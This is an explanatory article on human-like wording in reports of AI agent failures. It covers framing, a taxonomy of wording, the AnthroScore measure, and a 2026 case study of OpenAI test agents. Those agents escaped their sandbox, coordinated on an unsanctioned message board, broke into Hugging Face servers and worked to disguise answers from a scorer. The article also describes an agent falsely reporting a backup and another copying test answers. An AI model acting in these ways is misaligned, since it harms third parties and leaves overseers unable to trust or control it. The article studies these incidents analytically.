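# Human-like language in reports of AI agent failures and its effects on understanding, blame and repair

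## What AI agents are, how they fail, and who describes the failure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages or change files over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, manage databases and answer customers. Sometimes an agent deletes the wrong files or gets into a computer it should not have accessed, and the people who report the failure often describe the agent in human terms. After one agent erased a law professor's course materials, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* had a "humbled agent" admit to carelessness. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, objects to headlines that present AI systems as able to "lie", "scheme" or "want" things. It warns that readers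 may credit the software with independence and overlook the people who built, configured and deployed it. Defenders of such language answer that describing a complicated system in terms of goals and beliefs is often the most practical way to predict what it will do.

### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces more text. During training, software improves the model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a first stage that uses enormous quantities of data and a later stage that refines the result. The later stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Developers don't write the model's final behaviour as rules, so after an accident there may be no faulty line of code to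 find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that when an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users excessively, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about which training changes had combined to cause it.

A model acts by producing structured text that calls an outside function, as *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, reads that text and runs the function, so when an agent deletes a file, the software carries out the deletion. The software then passes the result back to the model as new input, and the model produces its next piece of text. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the whole arrangement as an execution loop of observing, planning, calling tools, updating memory and checking the outcome.

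"The agent deleted the table" summarizes several events. A model produced a delete command as text, the scaffolding passed it to a database, and the database accepted the password sent with it and ran the command. Whether the database runs a command depends on the permissions attached to the account or password. With a read-only password, the same command would produce an error message and leave the table intact. Ezell and colleagues list excessive access among the causes of incidents, and cite a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable.

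How much a system must do to count as an agent is partly a matter of convention. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They included only systems that could make at least three tool calls without help, work towards a high-level goal, make changes on a computer as well as read from it, and handle vague instructions. They describe agents with words such as "pursue" and "choose", but explain in a footnote that these are shorthand for computational processes, not claims about intention or consciousness.

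An agent's activity log records the system's inputs and outputs, including the user's request, the commands and their results, usually with times. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they act, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Investigators can use this trace to decide what to look into. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, for instance, the trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the software tests. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always match the computation behind the action.

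### How agents fail

Kumar, HN and colleagues write in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) that "agent failures are system failures", because a model's behaviour does damage in combination with passwords, tools, untrusted content and the authority people have given it. Their catalogue holds 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Some of these events are triggered by an attacker. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. In 92 of the records no attacker was involved, and 87 of those events ended in real harm to somebody. That share is weak evidence of how risky agents are, since near misses presumably seldom come to light, and Kumar and colleagues decline to infer any failure rate from their collection.

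Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend, and it needs no attacker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that gained access to the expected answers to a contract-analysis test and copied them out. The affected runs scored 47 out of 47, while the same set-up scored 68.1 per cent in a clean sandbox with no tools. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a sandbox as an isolated computing environment that restricts what a system can affect outside it, for instance by limiting its internet access or file permissions.

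An invented case, much duller than most headlines, is enough to raise nearly every dispute about wording. A company asks a coding agent to tidy its test system. The agent runs a delete command on the live customer table, then states that a backup exists when none does. This is the log:

```
09:14:02  REQUEST  "Tidy up the test system. Remove leftover tables."
09:14:20  COMMAND  connect with password from settings file  -> live database
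09:14:31  COMMAND  DROP TABLE customers;
09:14:32  RESULT   OK
09:14:50  MESSAGE  "Cleanup complete. A backup of the customers table exists."
```

DROP TABLE is the standard database command for deleting a table. No command before the last line of the log checks for a backup. The log also doesn't show that an engineer had reused one password for the test and live databases, or that the company had never switched backups on.

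A Russian news item, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had mixed up a live environment and a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The title begins with the model's statement that it was to blame ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"), while the summary draws a lesson about the dangers of unlimited access rights.

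### Why a fluent machine seems to have a mind

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to nonhuman things. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines it in roughly these terms and traces it to three causes: knowledge about people comes readily to mind, people want to explain what the things around them do, and people want company. The desire for an explanation is strong in someone who finds a customer table empty.

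People need little prompting to see human traits in things that aren't human. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched simple shapes move about a screen and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss it alongside ELIZA, an early chatbot whose superficial verbal cues led users to credit it with understanding and empathy. Language seems to be an especially strong trigger, and Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, offers a plausible reason. For most of history, open-ended and meaningful talk came overwhelmingly from humans, so people were rarely wrong to treat fluent speech as the sign of a mind. Freire and colleagues call this impression of a mind "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that a psychological description of a machine need not be a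 mistake.

*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they themselves said had none, especially when the system used language and responded to them. Some of this may be social habit more than belief. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) summarises work by Nass and Moon, who distinguished between applying social rules to computers without thinking and deliberately believing that the machine has human traits. A person who types "the agent lied" could be doing either. But some users do sincerely believe that these systems have minds. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025) that users credit language models with mental states, including emotions and consciousness, often against expert opinion.

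Unlike anthropomorphism, which happens in a person's head, framing happens in a text. Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His main illustration is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Subjects chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent took the certain option. When that option was worded as "400 people will die", 22 per cent took it. Entman stresses that frames also work by omission, because drawing attention to one feature draws it away from others.

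Two headlines about what appears to be the same accident offer different causes and so suggest different remedies. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives a technical cause, which suggests a bug fix (a junction is a link that makes one folder stand in for another). TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* goes on to say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "destroyed a developer's work" and that everyone should be careful around AI agents. Both headlines present the agent as the doer. Anthropomorphic framing goes further than either by describing a system in words that ordinarily apply to people, which suggests a mind, a motive or a character.

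### Who writes the report

A failure report is any account of an agent's harmful or unwanted action. It may come from the developer, the press, an incident database or the agent itself, and reports from these four sources are based on very different information.

The developer can usually see more of a failure than anyone else. It may hold the full log, the reasoning trace, the training history and a list of recent changes. It also has customers and a reputation to protect, and Ezell and colleagues judge that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. Firms also have a commercial reason to use human-like language. Brookings argues that they gain by selling their products as autonomous, and responsibility looks less clear when a system "decided" than when a company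 tested and released a product with known limits. The developer does not see everything, however. As of 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it stored nothing for some approved customers under special agreements. In the case of the deleted table, the agent's maker could find the command in its records, but only the company that used the agent would know about the shared password.

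Journalists seldom have any of this. They work from public material, such as a company statement, a screenshot or the agent's apology, and they need a story that people will read. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, put the apology in the headline, and the article's summary wrongly named Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, a coding tool that belonged to Anysphere. As Entman complained in earlier work, reporters can follow every rule of objectivity and still let the most skilful media operators impose their frame. The press can also put the important fact at the top, as Tom's Hardware did in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, whose long headline mentions that the agent had access to the production server.

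Incident databases collect failures so that others can learn from them, but they mostly reflect the press's view of those failures. Ezell and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, draw on news articles and hold no activity logs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that this favours novel and emotive incidents with a human story over technical ones. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident enters a database only if somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure and somebody reports it, and the biases at each stage multiply. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral is easily recorded, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably goes unrecorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that large English-speaking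 companies are also overrepresented in the entries.

Curators want wide coverage and comparable entries, so what they record depends heavily on the form they fill in. Most forms have fields for harm, severity and sector. The registry of Kumar and colleagues also has fields for the agent's role, its tools, the event's trigger and the safeguards in place, and it requires a verbatim quotation from a source. But public sources covered tool privileges so poorly that Kumar and colleagues left that field out of their analysis.

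The agent writes part of the account when it describes its work in a closing message, or when somebody asks it afterwards what went wrong. It works from the text of the request, the commands and the results, and has no information about a backup system it never queried. Whether a model can have interests is contested, but its training can still bias its account. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes how models optimised for human approval tend to put satisfying the user ahead of being correct. Such training might favour a reassuring line about a backup, though the log alone is not enough to establish that it did. How far to trust an agent's account of itself is a separate problem.

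Suppose the company's head of engineering now writes, "The agent lied about the backup." One question is whether the sentence is accurate, or at least useful to someone who has to predict and repair the system. The answer depends on the log, how the model works and what counts as lying. A separate question is how the sentence affects its readers: whom they blame, how far they trust the next agent and which repair they fund. Only evidence about readers can answer that. An accurate, useful description can still have bad effects. For example, "The agent mistook the live database for the test one" may be a fair summary that helps an engineer, but it may also lead a manager to replace the agent and leave the shared password in place.

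## The kinds of human-like wording and how common they are

"The agent deleted the table" and "The agent panicked and lied about the backup" can describe the same few lines of a log, but they make very different claims. An engineer can check the deletion in seconds, while it is far from clear that anyone could check the panic. Critics tend to object to all human-like language, and researchers tend to count it all together, so a critic can end up objecting to "lied" by citing figures about words like "learned".

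Most existing classifications sort words by the human trait they suggest. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and colleagues, 2024) has separate categories for words that present a system as a thinker, an agent or a communicator, and for metaphors from biology. Ryazanov and colleagues distinguish wording that merely spares readers the technical detail from a "genuine projection" of thought and feeling onto the machine. For an accident report, it is more useful to sort words by what must be true for them to be accurate. This gives four kinds: agentive wording, mental verbs, emotion words and moral words.

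### What each kind claims

Agentive wording is grammar that makes the system the doer of an action. "The agent deleted the table" means that the agent's output triggered the deletion. In the invented case of the customer table, the log supports this claim. The claim would be false if an engineer or a scheduled script had sent the command. Like "Frost cracked the pipe," it can be true even if its subject has no mind.

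Making software the subject of a verb can suggest that it has a mind, even if the verb itself does not. Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, draw on a linguistic account in which the typical doer is sentient, acts by choice and causes a change. Frost meets only the last condition, but a reader who knows little about software may assume that an AI agent meets all three. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to "ChatGPT helps the students", because the sentence treats the software as an agent in its own right and hides the people who build and use it. Similarly, "The agent deleted the table" may be just as true as "The company used one password for both databases", but it leaves out what the company did.

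Removing the AI agent from a sentence doesn't put the company back in. "Database destroyed", for example, names no doer. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the texts used for its experiment. One version described recommender systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other described them as sets of algorithms that "companies use to make predictions".

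A mental verb ascribes belief, knowledge, desire or intention. "The agent thought it was in the test system" is a claim about why the agent deleted the table, and it implies that the agent would not have done so if the input had clearly labelled the database as live. An engineer can test this by replaying the request many times with and without the label. If the agent deletes the table equally often either way, the explanation is wrong. "Knew" requires more, because the thing known must be true and the agent must have had some way to learn it. The log doesn't support "The agent knew there was no backup", because no command looked for a backup and no result mentioned one. Whether a system that passed every such test would really have beliefs is a philosophical question, but a mental verb can be clearly wrong whatever the answer.

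Some verbs that look mental don't describe a mental process. In "The agent needs a password", "needs" describes a requirement, as it does in "The car needs petrol". "Ignored" does imply a mental process, even though it looks like a plain report that nothing happened. Bender and Inie class it with the words for thinking, because only something that can pay attention can ignore. "The agent ignored the instruction" is false if the scaffolding had cut the instruction out of the model's input to save space.

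Emotion words ascribe feelings. "The agent panicked" could mean that something alarming in the input made the system depart from its usual behaviour, or that the system felt fear. The evidence here counts against the claim about behaviour, because no error, warning or deadline comes before the deletion, which follows eleven seconds after the connection as an ordinary step in a tidy-up. No log entry could refute the claim about fear, which is a good reason to leave it out of an incident report. Milder words also suggest feelings to some degree. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, advise researchers to write that a model's performance is poor in some setting rather than that it "struggles", since struggling implies an emotional state.

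Moral words ascribe wrongdoing. On the usual understanding, a person lies by stating something he or she believes to be false so that somebody else will believe it. Saying "The agent lied about the backup" therefore attributes a belief and an intention to the agent, as well as wrongdoing. The message at 09:14:50 was false, but nothing in the log indicates that the agent had information to the contrary. Suppose the log also showed that the agent requested a list of backups at 09:14:40 and got an empty list. The agent would then have contradicted its own input, and there would be a serious case for "lied". As things stand, "claimed, without checking, that a backup existed" describes everything the log shows. The word "lied" also assumes that software can do wrong, and more log lines would not settle whether it can.

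Many words belong to several kinds at once, so it seems best to sort them by the strongest claim they imply. Words about communication can be sorted the same way. "Said" adds little to "output a message", though Bender and Inie object to "told" because they think telling requires an intention to communicate. "Admitted" implies that what was admitted is true and discreditable. "Apologised" implies regret, if the apology is sincere.

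### Hard cases

Some of the most common words in failure reports have both a narrow technical sense and a broad human one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in a 2026 conference paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). They argue that terms such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent" carry both senses at once. Readers can therefore take the human sense when the writer meant the technical one.

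"Hallucinate" is the standard example. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. Engineers use the word for output that presents false or unsupported information as fact. In that sense, "The agent hallucinated a backup" accurately describes the log, and finding the backup would disprove it. Critics cited by Hou and colleagues object that the term suggests the system has experiences. It may also serve as an excuse, because people don't hallucinate on purpose.

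"Refused" requires a request, the means to carry it out, and a response that declines. The word would fit if the agent had replied that it would not delete any tables, but not if it had sent the command and the database had rejected a read-only password. "Refused" can also be harmless agentive wording. Network software has reported "connection refused" for decades without readers inferring a motive. The word becomes a mental verb when the writer adds a motive.

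Researchers also use "deception" as a technical label. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, accept that such terms have helped to characterise what models do, but want researchers to try describing the behaviour without ascribing intentions. For example, a test designer might count a model as deceptive if the correct answer is in its input and it outputs a false one more often when falsehood earns a higher score. If the score made no difference, the label would not apply. Reporting that "the model deceived its testers" without giving this definition can mislead readers, because deceit in ordinary English is intentional and usually morally wrong.

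The definition of "reward hacking" refers to the designers' intentions but not the agent's, although the term suggests a break-in. For the agent that copied out the answers to a contract-analysis test, the label would be false if the designers had allowed it to look them up. "Cheated" describes the same behavior in moral terms and adds that the agent broke a rule it was obliged to follow.

"Escape" can describe gas leaking from a pipe or a prisoner breaking out of jail. "The agent escaped its sandbox" is true in the first sense if the agent's commands reached a network that the sandbox should have closed off, but false if an administrator had deliberately left that connection open. To justify the comparison with a prisoner, a writer would need evidence of something like a wish to get out, such as repeated attempts to reach outside networks that the task gave the agent no reason to use.

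"Went rogue" is harder to defend than any of these. It implies that the agent was under control and broke away, usually for its own purposes. In the deleted-table case, the agent did more than it was asked to do but stayed within its permissions. The Tom's Hardware headline about the law professor combined "rogue" with "accidentally deletes", which is odd because going rogue is a deliberate act of defiance.

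### Measuring human-like language

To find out how common such wording is, researchers need a way to recognise it in thousands of texts. A list of suspicious words is the obvious method, but a list can't distinguish "The agent needs a password" from "The agent needs your love". Cheng and colleagues built AnthroScore to judge the whole sentence instead. It relies on a habit of English grammar, which mostly keeps "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. The procedure has four steps:

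1. Find each sentence that mentions the system and replace the mention with a blank. "The agent lied about the backup" becomes "____ lied about the backup".
2. Give the sentence to RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill gaps in text, which assigns a probability to every word that could go in the blank. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, and separately those of the non-human ones.
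3. Divide the human total by the non-human total and take the natural logarithm.
4. Average the results over all the sentences in the text.

In symbols, the score of a sentence *s* is

A(*s*) = ln( P_human(*s*) / P_non-human(*s*) )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the human pronouns a probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10. The ratio is 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.10. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other words and doesn't affect the score. A score of zero means that the sentence suits a person and a thing equally well. The logarithm makes the score symmetric, so swapping the two probabilities would give −1.10. In a random set of sentences from Cheng and colleagues' data, the average was −3.28, which means that the blank was about 27 times more likely to hold "it" than "he" or "she".

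The score tracks something people notice. Two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they judged human-like were significantly more likely to score above average. Sentences about people also scored much higher than sentences about software.

AnthroScore has blind spots that matter a good deal for failure reports. It blanks out the whole phrase around the system's name, including any adjective, so it would score "Rogue AI deletes syllabus" as "____ deletes syllabus" and lose the accusation in "rogue". Lonke and colleagues tested this weakness on 600 labelled examples and found that AnthroScore detected about 11 per cent of the phrases that give a system a human role, such as "AI coach", and about 2 per cent of possessives such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". They also suspect that an "it" elsewhere in the sentence pushes the model towards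 a non-human pronoun, which could affect sentences such as "The agent said it had panicked".

The score also ignores negation. Cheng and colleagues include a sentence beginning "Large language models don't actually think" among their high-scoring examples. It scores high because it discusses thinking in the way one discusses a person, even though it denies that the models think. The score also doesn't distinguish the four kinds of wording, since it gives only a single number whether the word is "decided", "panicked" or "lied". It works only in English, or at least only in languages with similar pronouns.

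An article's average score can hide the sentence that readers remember. If one sentence scores 1.10 and nine score the typical −3.28, the average is about −2.84, which looks thoroughly mechanical even if the high-scoring sentence is "The agent lied about the backup".

People don't agree perfectly either. When Lonke and colleagues had a second annotator relabel part of their data, agreement on the clear cases in one batch was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.39 when they included the borderline cases. People disagree about how common human-like language is partly because they disagree about what counts as human-like.

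### How common it is

The most direct evidence on mental verbs in the news comes from *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues in the journal Technical Communication Quarterly. Draisey (2026) reports in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* that they searched News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words from news articles in 20 countries, for "AI" and "ChatGPT" together with verbs such as "learns", "means", "understands" and "needs". The pairings were less common than earlier research and opinion pieces had led them to expect, and many weren't humanising when read in context.

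This is good evidence that journalists don't constantly write about AI as a thinking being, but it covers only one of the four kinds of wording. A search for verbs of thinking next to "AI" or "ChatGPT" would miss "Rogue agent wipes database". The result also depends on a disputed judgement about meaning. Mackiewicz regards phrases such as "AI needs" as not necessarily humanising, while Bender and Inie list a sentence about AI systems that "need more and more power every year" among their examples of misleading language. By Bender and Inie's definition, the same newspapers would contain considerably more humanising language.

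For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had annotators read 49 articles about AI from BBC News, The New York Times and The Register, and 601 abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology. The annotators marked each sentence that made a claim as free of human-like language, ambiguous ("the model learnt") or explicit ("the model understands"). At least some human-like language appeared in 43 of the 49 articles (88 per cent), but three quarters of the claims in those articles contained none.

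Someone could alarm readers by quoting only the 88 per cent, or reassure them by quoting only the 75. But the average article has about fifteen claims, so even a modest rate per claim puts human-like wording in nearly every article. The comparison between journalists and scientists is more informative. In this small set, journalists used human-like wording of either degree about as often as scientists did (24.5 per cent of claims against 22.7 per cent), but they used explicit wording more often (7.3 per cent against 2.9 per cent).

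Scientists have been using more human-like wording over time. Ibrahim and Cheng adapted AnthroScore, a measure of such wording, to identify abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. Among computer science papers posted online, the share with such a sentence rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024, and among those about large language models it reached 48 per cent. In an archive of language-technology research, the share rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022.

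Ibrahim and Cheng's automatic rate of 11 per cent comes from the same archive and year as the hand-labelled abstracts. Shardlow and colleagues' readers found some human-like language in 386 of about 600 abstracts, nearly six times that rate. Most of those were ambiguous cases, and the share with explicit wording, 12.6 per cent, is close to the automatic rate. But the two methods are probably flagging different abstracts, because when Shardlow and colleagues compared the original AnthroScore with their own labels, the correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match.

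Language about AI seems to be looser outside newspapers and journals. In a master's thesis on 3.4 million tweets and 23,000 news articles, de Haan (2025) found markedly more human-like language on Twitter than in the news. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied AnthroScore to 21,773 items about language models and health from five sources (news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit). Typical scores were below zero in all five. TikTok and Reddit had the widest spread, with some scores near or above 2. A score of 2 means the wording is about seven times more likely to suit a person than a thing. One example was "my chatbot cares about me". The verbs with the highest scores included "learn", but also "arrive", "terrify" and "baffle". The last two describe people's feelings about AI, not feelings attributed to it, which is another reason for caution with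 the scores.

None of these studies looks at failure reports separately. They cover health advice, research results and AI news in general, where "The model was trained on medical records" is a normal sentence. Someone explaining why a database vanished has to describe an action and its cause, and probably uses human terms more often, though how much more often is unknown.

### Six headlines and a database entry

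The table sorts six headlines about agents that destroyed data, and the OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, by kind of wording. These examples illustrate the kinds of wording that appear in such reports, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind is, because all seven concern deletions that made the news.

| Report | Agentive wording | Mental words | Emotion words | Moral words |
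|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, law professor's syllabus | "deletes" | "accidentally" | "humbled" | "rogue" |
| Tom's Hardware, TV show's edit | "deletes" | none | none | none |
| SC Media UK, 48,000 files | "deletes" | none | none | none |
| TechRadar, 48,000 files | "destroyed" | none | none | none |
| Mallett, company database | "wiped" | none | "apologized" | none |
| Antipov, mixed-up databases | "reported" | none | none | "to blame" |
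| OECD, Replit database | "deletes" | "ignored" | none | "fakes", "fabricated" |

Several of these classifications are arguable. "Accidentally" is an adverb, but it implies that the agent did not intend what it did, so it makes a claim about the agent's mental state. "Apologized" is an emotion word only if the apology is taken to express regret. A stricter reader would say that the agent output an apology and move the word to the first column.

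Every item has agentive wording, and three of the six headlines have no other human-like wording. Those three could all be accurate and still differ in usefulness. For instance, the one about the TV show describes the agent as "unsupervised", which raises the question of who should have been supervising it. The stronger words appear mostly in a few items. Antipov's "to blame" repeats a judgment that the software generated about itself.

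The database entry uses human-like wording, which is surprising in a catalogue of incidents. It describes the tool as ignoring instructions and inventing data "to cover up the error". That phrase implies a purpose, and to support it an investigator would need evidence that the false data appeared because it would hide the deletion. The entry gives none. The next paragraph, which explains why the event counts as an incident, refers instead to the "malfunction and misuse" of an AI system, wording that suggests a faulty product rather than a culprit. The monitor labels both passages as AI-generated, so one AI system has described another's failure in words that imply guilt.

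Brookings argues that human-like language may conflict with established principles of AI governance, such as the OECD's own, which emphasize transparency and accountability. The OECD does state that the monitor's contents are not its official views.

### How much of it began with the companies

Bender and Inie say that the media have largely let AI companies set the terms of the debate, "right down to the terminology". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) go further in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the American privacy group EPIC. They argue that describing AI systems as learning, thinking and deciding helps large technology firms control the discussion about regulation.

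AI companies have supplied some of the human-like vocabulary. *I Am Begging AI Companies to Stop Naming Features After Human Processes*, a magazine column, quotes a launch announcement for models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". It also criticizes the use of "memories" for a chatbot's stored notes about the user, such as where he lives and what food he hates. A journalist who reports that an agent "thought for two minutes and then deleted the files" may just have taken "thought" from the product's on-screen label.

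But the habit is older than these companies. Bender and Inie quote Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who complained in 1976 about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood anything. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they were most likely to fool the researchers who chose them. The terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" also came from research.

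The media studies don't settle how much of their human-like wording journalists borrow from companies. Cheng and colleagues compared research abstracts with 13,719 news headlines about the same body of work and found more human-like language in the headlines, but the study can't show whether editors, university press offices or companies added it. They found no significant rise in such language in the headlines between 2007 and 2023, which is some evidence against blaming recent marketing, although the headlines were about research papers, not products. The most extreme examples came from people on Reddit and TikTok describing their own chatbots, which would be unexpected if company language were the main source. None of these studies traced a particular phrase from a company announcement into the press, as they would need to do to measure the companies' share.

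The source of human-like wording in failure reports probably differs by the kind of wording. "Agent", "thinking" and "reasoning" are terms companies use for their products. A marketing department is unlikely to want "rogue" in a headline about its software, and no evidence here traces the word to one. Apologies and confessions come from the product itself. DeVrio and colleagues collected 395 examples of text from language systems that people had described as human-like or harmful, and sorted the expressions in them into 19 types, including expressions of vulnerability. One came from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had failed to answer a question and responded, "Sorry! That's on me." Developers influence how their models phrase such things through training, so when a reporter writes that an agent apologised, the company has helped shape the wording even if it gave the reporter no comment.

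## One break-in told in two ways: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

Readers can rarely check the wording of a failure report, because the company keeps the log. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is an unusual case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face's servers. Two long investigation reports came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profit research groups. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story for a general audience in *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026), and a public quarrel about anthropomorphism followed. Patel worked mainly from the two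 reports, so the three accounts rest on much the same evidence and differ mostly in their wording and in what they include.

### From a missing file to a break-in

According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which it had no way to access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent's attempts to get online failed, but they left a file on an internal server that many agents used to fetch software. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were reading such notes and adding their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

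In late June the same thing happened during a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. On 26 June agents taking the test gained administrator rights on the server, and by 4 July their traffic had made the server stop working. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes it had identified and resumed testing on 7 July.

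A day later agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. METR counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of these were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. For these tests OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

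The agents had little need to attack anyone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that within four hours they had a way to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But the instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and messages on the board warned that the scorer would read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had got the answer another way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answer and passed. Instead they spent days on ways to disguise where it had come from. METR concludes that this work led to the attack on Hugging Face, chiefly as a way to learn how the scorer operated.

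On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's research systems led the company to investigate. It connected the two incidents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

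### The same events in different words

| Event | Patel | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange notes on a server | "secret AI civilizations" | "unsanctioned message board" | "unauthorized communication" |
| More agents come across the notes | "giddy with excitement" | "expressed great excitement" | "found the message board" |
| Agents look for ways round the test | "conspiracy" | "cheating research" | "reward hacking" |
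| Agents risk failing their own task in a shared experiment | "sacrifice" | "self-risking experiments" | not described |
| Many runs stop at once on 12 July | "dying all at once" | "a large number of agent runs had ended" | not described |

"Civilization" implies more than any other term in the table. By contrast, the investor Jared Kubin, quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, wrote that the agents "literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". This describes the form of the messages accurately, but omits that the text in those names changed what hundreds of other agents did next. "Civilization" overstates the event by suggesting a people with a continuous history. Patel describes three civilizations, each rising "from the predecessor's ashes", but two different mechanisms connected them. OpenAI wiped the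 first board when it rebuilt the server, but training had rewarded agents for using such channels, so new copies of the model were more likely to use them again. The second mechanism was more like inheritance, because later agents found files that earlier ones had left behind.

Patel explains both mechanisms correctly, but the metaphor leads to an error. The essay describes the third civilization as a single successor, built on a newer model, that took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI describes separate test runs on 19 July and attributes only one of them to the newer model.

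METR's phrase about excitement is a claim about text, while "giddy" is a claim about a feeling. Anyone with the agent's reasoning trace could confirm METR's claim, because the trace contained the words "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Venkatesh Rao takes a position between the two in his newsletter Contraptions: the outburst doesn't prove that the system felt anything, but it does establish that the system represents the discovery in an "excitement-shaped" way.

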